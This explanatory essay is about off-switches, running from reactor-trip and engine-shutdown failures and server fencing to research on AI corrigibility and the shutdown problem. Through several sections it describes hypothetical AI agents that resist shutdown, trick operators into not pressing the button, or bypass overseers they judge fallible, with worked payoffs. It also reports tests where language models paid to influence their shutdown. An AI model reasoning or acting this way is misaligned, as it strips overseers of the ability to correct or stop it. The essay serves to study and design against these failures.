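If a tenth of failures are shared, the probability that both breakers fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.001. That is about ten times what it would be if the failures were independent. A third breaker of the same type would hardly help, because the shared cause would still disable all three with probability 0.001.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated a real failure of this kind at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey. The electric power that held the control rods out of the reactor's core flowed through two breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods and shut the reactor down.

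On 22 February 1983, while operators were starting up the reactor, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. The NRC's analysis of the danger, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, reports that an operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. The rods dropped and the reactor stopped, so nobody realised that the automatic trip had failed.

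The plant started up again, and on 25 February both breakers stuck a second time. This time, 25 seconds passed before the manual trip. Even then, the first failure was not obvious. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued that day, noted that the manual and automatic trips on 22 February had been almost simultaneous, so nobody could tell which had stopped the reactor. The owner's staff worked out the answer on 26 February, when the NRC's inquiries led them to read the computer printout more closely.

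The manual trip worked because it had a second way to open the breakers. The automatic signal cut the current to a coil, which should have released a latch and opened the breaker, but the latch had jammed. A design is fail-safe only against particular faults. This one, like the wiring of a lathe's stop button, was fail-safe against a broken wire but not against a jammed latch. The manual trip also sent current to another coil, the shunt trip, which opened the breaker. The shunt trip is not fail-safe, because a broken wire disables it, but it worked both times.

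*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports the NRC staff's conclusion that the main cause was excessive wear, which poor lubrication and improper maintenance had accelerated. The plant had never had a preventive maintenance programme for these breakers. In 1974, after one stuck at another plant, the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended cleaning and lightly lubricating them.

In more recent warnings, single breakers had stuck at four other power stations and at Salem's own Unit 2, where it happened in August 1982 and again in January 1983. When a breaker stuck during operation, the other one opened and the reactor stopped as it should, so the redundancy made the fault look minor. After the January failure, technicians cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the trip mechanisms at Unit 1 too, under work orders that classed the job as unrelated to safety. Both of Unit 1's breakers opened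 properly on 20 February, two days before they both failed.

The NRC's risk analysis estimated the effect of this kind of dependence. It normally assumed that the first half of the automatic trip system would fail 1.5 times in 1,000. If the second half were independent, both would fail about twice in a million. But the analysis assumed a 19% chance that the second half would fail if the first had, so both would fail almost three times in 10,000, more than a hundred times as often. It also assumed a one-in-ten chance that the operators wouldn't trip the reactor by hand. With both breakers stuck, it estimated a 0.23% chance of core damage in each of the two events.

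In July 1983, the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* required plants with such breakers to make the automatic signal operate the shunt trip as well. It also required better maintenance and regular testing. According to the minutes of an NRC meeting the month before, one participant, W. Kerr, objected to another proposed remedy, a separate shutdown system of a different type. He asked how this matched a problem that came from poor maintenance and poor management. His question was reasonable, since people who neglect one system may neglect two. Still, the shunt trips were in the same neglected breakers and worked on both occasions, which is some evidence that a different mechanism helps even when maintenance is bad.

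The operator of an AI system could repeat Salem's mistake by installing two stop buttons that send their commands through the same management program. If the program hangs, neither button works, and adding a third wouldn't help. A breaker on the servers' power supply would still work because it doesn't depend on the program.

### A reactor that stopped on one side

Three years before Salem, a reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama had only partly shut down. On 28 June 1980, operators began a routine shutdown of Unit 3 from about a third of full power. Each of its 185 control rods had its own drive, but 76 failed to go all the way in, all of them on the east side of the core, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980). After a second attempt 59 rods were still partly out, and after a third, 47. All the rods were in after the fourth, about 15 minutes after the first. The flow, temperature and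 pressure of the coolant remained normal throughout.

Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, traced the problem to pipes that the drives shared. High-pressure water pushes a piston that moves each rod into the core, and the water on the other side of the piston flows into large pipes, one set for the east side of the reactor and one for the west. These pipes are normally empty, but the east set was already almost full. The rods on that side stopped moving when the pipes had no room for more water.

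Between attempts, the operators drained the pipes for 93 seconds and then for 53. Lanik calculated that this made room for about 18 gallons and then 10, which roughly matched how far the rods moved on the second and third attempts.

To prevent this, the reactor had four switches that were supposed to sense when too much water had collected and shut the reactor down while the rods still had room to move. But the switches were in a tank on the west side, and water from the east pipes had to reach it through 150 feet of two-inch pipe with very little slope. The tank could empty faster than this pipe filled it, so the east pipes could fill up while the tank stayed nearly dry. Having four switches gave good protection if one of them broke, but it didn't help if the water never reached the tank they were all in.

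Lanik never established where the water had come from. The most likely cause was a blocked drain or vent. The first attempt may have cleared the blockage, or the inspectors may have removed it by accident. Lanik also found that one blockage on the west side could fill both sets of pipes and disable all 185 rods, even though their drives were separate.

Investigators later found another way the rods could fail to insert. Compressed air held the drives' valves shut. If the air failed completely, the valves opened and the rods went in, so the system failed safely. But if the pressure dropped only partly, the valves could open a little and leak water into the discharge pipes without moving the rods. Lanik's figures allow a leak of up to 370 gallons a minute into pipes that held about 600 gallons, so a leak could have filled them and disabled rapid shutdown in under two minutes. Smaller leaks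 were more likely, but problems with the air supply were not uncommon.

The NRC's remedy was to release the rest of the air automatically whenever the pressure fell too low. The valves would then open fully, and the rods would go in while there was still room for the water. The reactor was safe with full air pressure or with none, but not in between, so the new equipment turned a partial failure into a complete one. The operator of an AI agent might do something similar by stopping the agent as soon as its monitor starts to lose records, instead of letting it run with half of them missing.

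### The engine that would not shut down

Stopping a machine isn't always safe. On 4 November 2010, Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people, was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines at about 7,000 feet. Fragments tore through the left wing, but the crew landed safely at Changi Airport. When they then followed the normal procedure for shutting down the engines, engine 1, the outer one on the left, kept running.

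The running engine was dangerous because fuel was leaking from the left wing. The report by Australia's air accident investigators, the ATSB, describes how firefighters spread water and foam under the wing while the passengers left by stairs on the right-hand side. The last passengers got off about two hours after landing. According to NYCAviation, the crew switched the engine's master switch off again, pressed its fire button and discharged the fire-extinguisher bottles. Fire crews then sprayed water into the engine. It stopped about three hours after landing, when they pumped firefighting foam into the inlet.

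When an engine other than Engine 1 burst, one fragment cut bundles of wires in the front of the left wing, and another cut wires under the fuselage that backed up some of the same systems. The damage probably disconnected the cockpit from Engine 1's shutdown controls. If so, a single accident disabled both a link and its back-up, even though designers had run them through different parts of the aircraft.

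Designers have good reason to make aircraft engines fail-operational in flight, so that they keep running if they lose contact with the cockpit. At 7,000 feet, with one engine destroyed and others damaged, losing another because of a cut wire would have put the aircraft in more danger. Once the aircraft was standing in leaking fuel, however, stopping the engine became safer, but the cut wires could no longer carry the command.

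The foam worked because it didn't depend on those wires. An engine needs air as well as fuel, so the fire crews could stop it by cutting off its air, even though they couldn't send it a command. The foam was a slow and messy off-switch. Engine 1 also powered the cockpit voice recorder, and Australian Aviation's *QF32 CVR overwritten due to engine fault as engine removed* (2010) reports that the recorder kept running during the delay until it had erased the sound of the original failure.

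### Why clusters cut the power to a silent computer

Everyone at the airport could hear that the engine was still running. But the operator of a distant server usually has to rely on its messages, and a lack of messages is much harder to interpret.

Engineers who build computer clusters often have to work out whether a silent server has failed. Suppose one server runs a railway's ticket sales and another stands by to replace it. The first sends the spare a short message every second to report that it is working. Then the messages stop. If the first server has crashed, the spare should take over at once. But the network cable between them may have come loose while the first server goes on selling tickets, or the first server may have frozen for a minute and be about to resume in the middle of a sale.

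If the spare takes over while the first server is still working, both may sell the last seat on the same train. Worse, both may write to the same part of a shared disk and corrupt the railway's records. Engineers call this split brain. Waiting longer before the takeover makes it less likely but can't rule it out, because a broken cable can block the first server's signals to the spare for a week while that server keeps selling tickets.

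The usual solution is fencing. The cluster makes sure the unresponsive server can do no more harm, often by cutting its power through a remotely controlled switch. Some engineers call this STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head". The cluster starts the replacement only after the switch confirms that the power is off. If no confirmation comes, a cautiously configured cluster leaves the service down, since an hour without ticket sales does less damage than scrambled records.

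Confirmation that the server is off has to come from something that doesn't fail along with it. Many servers contain a small second computer that can switch the main one off remotely, but it often draws on the same power supply. When that supply fails, both stop responding. The server is off, but the cluster can't confirm it, so the spare never starts. A separate power switch with its own supply avoids this, for much the same reason that a different trip mechanism helped at Salem.

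A cluster can also fence a server by blocking its access to the shared disk. This protects the records, but the server keeps running and can still send emails or make payments. Cutting the power is therefore the stronger measure for an AI agent, at least for the part of the agent running on that server.

An operator who presses stop and then sees no new entries in an agent's log has the same problem as the standby server. The agent may have stopped, or the program that writes the log may have crashed while the agent carries on. She needs evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as how much power the agent's server is drawing, the traffic leaving it or new logins to the company's bank account.

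Clusters with fencing already have a good off-switch for each server, and it is tested fairly often because faults trigger it. So redundancy doesn't always make servers harder to switch off. But the cluster uses the switch to keep the service going. Its software typically has a target, say ten working servers, and starts a new one whenever the number falls below it, so an operator who cuts off the servers one at a time may just get replacements. She should first set the target to zero, so that the software stops the servers itself, and then use the power switches on any that are still running.

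## Whether a machine has reason to leave its switch alone

Cluster software replaces lost servers without aiming to resist its operator, who can stop it by changing a setting. An AI agent that plans ahead could be harder to stop, because it may plan around a shutdown as it would any other obstacle.

### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal for a robot, meaning a goal the robot pursues because it helps achieve another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote a shorter version from their co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

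Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring its owner a cup of coffee, and it chooses the plan most likely to achieve that. It does not value its own existence. But if someone is likely to switch it off before it reaches the café, it has reason to disable the switch first, because doing so makes it more likely to deliver the coffee.

A robot has reason to tamper with its switch only if it has information about the switch, can do something about it, and compares plans by their results. Even then, it may do better to leave the switch alone. For example, if the owner would notice the tampering and lock the front door, a robot sent out for coffee would be less likely to get it.

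Some people think an AI system has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody explicitly programs it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, for this view. It is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to fear death as animals do, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, because the coffee robot has a reason to resist even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

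A better objection, from an essay by Tim Tyler, is that designers can set the value of being switched off. If the robot scores 10 for delivering coffee and also 10 for shutting down when somebody presses the switch, it loses nothing by shutting down and has no reason to resist. But designers have to get the number right, which turns out to be difficult.

A designer who does not think about shutdown will probably not get it right by luck. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a proof based on swapping scores. Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar situation can either shut down, which its goal scores at 5, or keep returning to some other state, which scores 1 a visit. Later visits count for less, and all the visits together are worth three times the first. Shutting down wins by 5 to 3. If we swap the two scores, staying on wins by 15 to 1. Every goal that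 favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on. Some goals, such as one that scores the two states at 2 and 1, favour staying on whichever state gets the higher score.

The proof assumes that the robot can't return to any state it met in training, so training hasn't determined how it scores the states it can now reach. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticises an earlier argument of this kind by Turner and colleagues, objects that a fact about most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how the agent will behave. That seems right, since developers don't choose goals at random. It also objects that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat, and researchers have proposed several.

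### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot with a positive reason to keep its off-switch. Their robot aims to do what is best for a person, measured by a number called utility, but it is uncertain what she wants. It is considering one action, which it can take at once, bypassing the switch. It can also switch itself off, which has a utility of 0, or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

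Suppose a gardening robot is considering cutting down an old tree. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the owner would like more light, which would make cutting it down worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that she is fond of the tree, which would make cutting it down worth −8. Cutting the tree down without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the robot waits for the owner's decision and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The difference of 3.2 is the expected loss that she prevents.

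More generally, let U be the utility of the action, and let E[U] be its average over the robot's uncertainty. If the robot doesn't ask, it can get the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits, it gets E[max(U, 0)], which is never less, because the owner picks the better of U and 0 in each case, while the robot must make one choice for all cases. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its switch alone even if it is 99% confident that she wants the tree gone.

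The robot has reason to leave its switch alone only if the owner's choice depends on what she wants. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of what she wanted, waiting through the storm would be worth only 1.4, and the robot would have good reason to fit a lightning conductor. It would have the same reason to disable a switch that somebody pressed at random.

Real owners sometimes choose wrongly. If the owner errs with probability e whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

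0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e.

This is more than 2.8 when e is below 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35, so the robot should wait even for an owner who is wrong one time in three. If the robot is instead 99% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 9.98e. The limit then falls to about 0.008, so an owner who is wrong once in a hundred decisions is not reliable enough. If the robot is certain, it has reason to bypass any owner who might stop it by mistake.

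Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the owner allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). She makes no mistakes when β is 0 and chooses at random when β is very large. If β is 5, she wrongly saves the tree about 12% of the time and wrongly sacrifices it about 17% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.7.

For a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting:

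Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the owner's probability of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more by waiting when it is more uncertain or its owner is more discerning, but it loses more whenever she overrules a strong opinion.

One example is a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch, and it is right to ignore the toddler. But an overconfident machine would also ignore an adult, who might be right to switch it off.

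Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it could learn the same thing from her diary, it might do better to disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself.

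### Nervous owners and inattentive ones

A human can err by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one, and the two mistakes affect the robot's choice differently. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a fallible human as a rational player whose goal is sometimes reversed. The analysis works for any probability distribution, not just a bell curve. The robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and how reliable the human is in each case.

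If the tree's owner stops a good action with probability s and allows a bad one with probability b, waiting for her decision is worth 6(1 − s) − 3.2b, while acting without her is worth 2.8. If she never stops a good action but allows half the bad ones, waiting is worth 4.4, so the robot should wait. If she approves everything, waiting is also worth 2.8, so the robot has no reason to either disable the switch or keep it. If she never allows a bad action but stops 60% of the good ones, waiting is worth only 2.4, so the robot should act without her.

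If the robot is 99% confident that an action is good, it will bypass an operator who stops even one good action in a hundred. This is awkward because people who supervise dangerous machines are often told to stop them if in any doubt. The robot therefore has the most reason to bypass an operator who follows these instructions, and no reason to bypass one who isn't paying attention.

Wängberg and colleagues also treat the robot and the human as players who may be in conflict. The robot aims to benefit the human, but the two can disagree about what is good for her, and a robot that thinks her judgement is poor enough will not let her decide.

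### When the designers make a mistake

In the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain about what the owner wants, but its designers have correctly described the possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they haven't. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the game, a machine learns what a person wants from what she does.

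Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to one type of human and −50 to another. The two types are equally likely, and the robot doesn't know which one it is dealing with. There is also a one-in-ten chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the robot values the −50 outcome at +54.

The faulty robot is still uncertain about the human's type, but this no longer makes it defer. It scores the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whichever type she is. It can learn only her type from an order to shut down, so the order gives it no reason to obey. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2 points, she would do better never to switch the robot on.

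Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down whenever the human tells it to. The human can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it does anything else. That gives her 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which she can order it to shut down, it will, and the disaster becomes possible again.

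*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already given a cruder example. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by switching it off.

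An off-switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake. But the off-switch game guarantees that the robot will accept a shutdown only if the designers got its goals and beliefs right, including all the possibilities it is uncertain about. Carey argues for systems in which only one small, checked part has to work. This is much easier to achieve, though the operator must also still be able to reach that part.

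### When the human and the machine have different information

Even a correctly designed assistant may sometimes do better not to wait for a perfectly rational human. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a woman who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has some code for the job, and only the assistant can tell whether it is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

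| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. Overall, they average 1 point.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern, refuse it on version 1.0 and accept it on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average payoff would be 2.

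Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait, without any loss, if the human has all of its information or it can pass all of it on. Otherwise, giving her more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks her. If she can see the whole number, they do best when it asks about only one of two kinds of code. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer of the decisions. In another example, letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

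The assistant bypasses the human in these cases because doing so is better for her, so this is not a fault in the usual sense. But an operator who finds that her assistant has acted without asking can't easily tell whether she has this assistant or the faulty robot with the sign error. The game also lasts only one round and has no penalty for asking. In practice, an assistant whose questions interrupt her all day would have another reason to ask less.

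### Setting the value of a shutdown

Soares and colleagues looked for a machine that obeys its off-switch even when it has the wrong goal. They call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without hindering or manipulating the people in charge. Their shutdown problem is to combine an ordinary goal with a goal of shutting down, so that the machine:

1. shuts down when somebody presses its button;
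2. has no incentive to prevent a press;
3. has no incentive to cause one;
4. builds other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Tyler's design, which is the obvious one, gives the agent a fixed score for shutting down after a press. Soares and colleagues proved that if this score is too low, the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely, when it has that option. If the score is too high, the agent will accept a loss to make a press more likely, when it has that option.

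Suppose finishing the task scores 10 and the operator will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can use a trick to lower that probability to 0.1, but the trick delays the task and reduces its score to 9. If shutting down after a press scores c, the agent's expected score is 5 + 0.5c if it leaves her alone and 8.1 + 0.1c if it tricks her, so the trick is better when c is below 7.75. If another trick also reduces the task's score to 9 but raises the probability of a press to 0.9, the agent has reason to use it when c is above 10.25.

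Any shutdown value between 7.75 and 10.25 is therefore safe in this example. If the agent lost nothing by tricking her, only 10 would be safe. The right value also changes as the agent works. If the agent finds a way to make its task worth 1,000, it has a strong reason to resist a shutdown worth 10. Tyler is right that designers can set the value of a shutdown, but a fixed value will not stay right for long in a capable agent.

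Designers also can't easily solve the problem by adding a penalty for tampering, because the agent then has an incentive to look for ways of affecting the operator that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such a penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose goal is to shut themselves down. If such a system gained access to its own off-button, it would press it, so an escape from human control would end in a shutdown. Soares and colleagues had warned that a system that couldn't reach the button might do harm on purpose to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks. Their argument is easier to accept for a system with few ways of doing harm than for one that runs a power grid.

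### Making the machine indifferent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person holding a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent system could still misbehave if it first gained control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore considers making the system indifferent to whether the detonator goes off.

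Soares and colleagues work this out for their shutdown problem. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets the score for shutting down plus a compensation:

compensation = (expected score if nobody presses) − (expected score for shutting down if somebody does).

The compensation changes with the agent's prospects, so the designers don't have to guess a fixed number. The agent always expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the switch, so it won't give up anything to prevent or cause a press. The compensation doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press, so the agent still shuts down. This guarantee assumes that the agent can still shut down at that point and that the designers have correctly defined shutting down. Soares and colleagues note that this definition is hard to write. For example, it is unclear whether an agent halfway through constructing a building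 should stop the cranes at once or take down what it has built.

The compensation also makes the agent act as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. It could make the button stop them too, but that would delay the project by a minute. It won't accept even that delay, because it plans only for the case in which nobody presses the button. If somebody does press it, the agent stops but the machines keep digging.

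In another of their examples, the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses its off-switch whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score when the button isn't pressed is 10. The agent gets that same score as compensation when the arm presses the button after tails. It gets 10 either way, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead do something destructive after bad luck, to make people press the button.

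Carey found a further weakness in a simple version that calculates the compensation only when the agent reaches the point where someone could stop it. The method works if the agent loses a little by avoiding that point, but if it gains a little, perhaps because it can use the shutdown equipment for something else, it avoids that point.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an improved method called causal indifference. The agent plans for both a world where somebody presses the button and a world where nobody does, and its actions can't change how much weight each world gets. It therefore has a reason to make the construction machines obey. It gains nothing from the arm, because the coin still lands tails half the time in the world without a press. But it has no reason to make sure the operator is properly informed, so she may not realise that she ought to press.

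### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid its operator without any information about what an off-switch is. Suppose a warehouse robot can use a main aisle, where a supervisor stops it half the time, or a back aisle, where she can't reach it. A trip down the main aisle scores 10 if she lets it finish and 0 if she stops it. A trip down the back aisle always scores 7.

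Sarsa, a common learning method, rates a move partly by what the robot actually does next, including stopping when the supervisor makes it. It comes to rate the main aisle at about 5, so the robot learns to use the back aisle. Another method, Q-learning, rates a move by the best next move available, whether or not the supervisor lets the robot make it. It rates the main aisle at 10, so the robot keeps taking the main aisle past her.

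In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied how to ensure that an agent doesn't learn to prevent or seek interruptions. They proved that some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property, and that others, such as Sarsa, can easily be modified to have it. If people don't interrupt too often, the agent eventually learns the behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. They extended the result to an idealised learner with unlimited computing power, in environments where nothing happens by chance.

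This lowers performance, much as indifference does. The robot in the main aisle averages 5 points instead of the 7 it could have had, because it rates the aisle without taking the supervisor into account. The guarantee also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, and a language model may have learned a good deal about shutdown from its training text before anyone tries to stop it.

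### Agents that lack a preference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised the difficulty that Soares and colleagues had found. Thorstad describes one of Thornley's theorems, about an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. He also assumes that the agent plans by working backwards from its last decision, and that its preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

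Such an agent chooses whichever action leads to the range of futures it prefers. It prevents humans from pressing its switch if it expects to do more good by staying on, and causes them to press it if it expects to do more good by being off. Thorstad thinks many agents would plausibly expect to do more good by staying on.

Thornley's solution is to build agents with incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor are indifferent between them. People often seem to have incomplete preferences too. Someone may have no preference between a week in Rome and a week walking in Norway, and still have none if the trip to Rome becomes £5 cheaper. If she had been indifferent, the £5 saving would have made her prefer Rome.

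Thornley's agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose that an agent will score 3 if somebody shuts it down after one hour and 6 if it runs for two, and that each is equally likely. Resisting shutdown lowers its score by 1 point but raises the chance of a two-hour run to 90%. An agent that maximises its average score resists, because resisting raises the average from 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. Thornley's agent instead considers each length separately, and resisting lowers its score from 3 to 2 in a one-hour run and from 6 to 5 in a two-hour run. Resisting is worse at both lengths, so it doesn't resist. It is still useful because it prefers the better of any two runs of equal length.

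This assumes that resisting leaves the agent worse off. If disabling the switch gained the agent a point in runs of both lengths, the agent would prefer to disable it by the same comparison. Developers would also have to train real systems to have such preferences, and the systems would have to keep them in unfamiliar situations.

The training method rewards an agent less each time it repeats a run length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while doing well at each one. Thornley first used the method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* to train simple agents that move around a grid, and they learned to do both.

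In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) later tested it on more advanced agents and on language models. They report that their agents trained by trial and error were 11% or 18% more useful than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. They then put the language models in a situation unlike their training, where the models could pay to influence when a shutdown happened. The average probability of their doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

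The share of prompts on which influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice fell much further, from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. But developers usually have a language model pick its output at random according to the probabilities, so this drop is less reassuring than it would be if the models always made their most likely choice. A model that gives something up to influence its shutdown three times in ten is not reliable. The tests are better evidence that the training carries over to new situations at all than that it makes the models reliable.

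*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. Its machine is uncertain about what the human wants, and each of its possible actions is paired with an instruction either to shut down or to continue. The analysis requires preferences about the action to be independent of preferences about shutdown. The coffee robot's preferences were connected, because it avoided shutdown only for the sake of the coffee.

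### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Most of these proposals try to give the machine the right incentives. Carey and Everitt instead define what a machine has to do, whatever its reasons. They call it shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the human tells it to, along with any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given her information, she should expect stopping to be better than continuing.
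- **Caution:** on average, shutting it down would leave her no worse off than some neutral level, which they set at 0.

They prove that such a machine does her no harm on average. Whenever stopping would be better, a vigilant human asks the machine to stop, and an obedient machine does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So on average she does at least as well as if she had always stopped the machine, and caution ensures that always stopping it is no worse than 0 on average.

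Caution is needed because a machine could otherwise obey every order and keep its operator well informed, but make itself so indispensable that she never has good reason to stop it. For example, an air traffic control system might let the manual back-up procedures lapse. A vigilant controller would then leave it running even if it worked badly, because stopping it would be worse.

Carey and Everitt also consider a machine that shuts down when it should but doesn't obey orders. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what is good for her, then does the opposite of what she asks. The result suits her for now, but it wouldn't if she came to care simply about being obeyed. A machine that is obedient and ensures vigilance still leaves her no worse off than a shutdown would if her wishes change, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

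Their definition still permits some manipulation. A machine might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might rightly decide to let it continue. Building a machine that meets the definition is also very hard. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that meets it if any possible behaviour can, but the algorithm needs an accurate account of what is good for the human. They acknowledge that designers who had such an account could tell the machine to do what is good for the human, and would have much less need for an off-switch.

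More practical suggestions for now include training machines to explain the consequences of their plans, having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, and favouring actions whose effects are small or reversible. None of these ensures that the human will always ask for a shutdown when she should. Vigilance depends on her as well as the machine, so the same obedient machine can be shutdown instructable with one operator but not with another who ignores its warnings.

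## Whether people would notice and act in time

An operator who heeds every warning can still press the switch too late. Wiener illustrated this with a car that hits a wall before its driver can react. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needs a second and a half to see the wall and move her foot covers 45 metres before she touches the brake. If the wall comes into view 40 metres ahead, she will hit it however good the brakes are.

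Even if premise 2 of the switch argument is true and the operator can stop the machine at will, she prevents a particular harm only if she does it early enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm

The time people need to notice a problem and stop the machine, and the time they have before it causes harm, are both measured from the moment the machine starts to go wrong. A good off-switch shortens only the time it takes to stop the machine. If harm builds up gradually, there is no single deadline, and each minute of delay adds to the damage.

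Wiener thought the operator's information mattered as much as the switch. He compared an operator without it to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense where his limbs are. Wiener warned that if a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The machine doesn't have to be fast for this to happen. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The factory may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

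### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

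Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent out its customers' orders, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a program Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders happened to activate it. The old program no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept filling orders that were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million for each minute the software ran.

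Knight's first warning came at about 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the disused program. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them.

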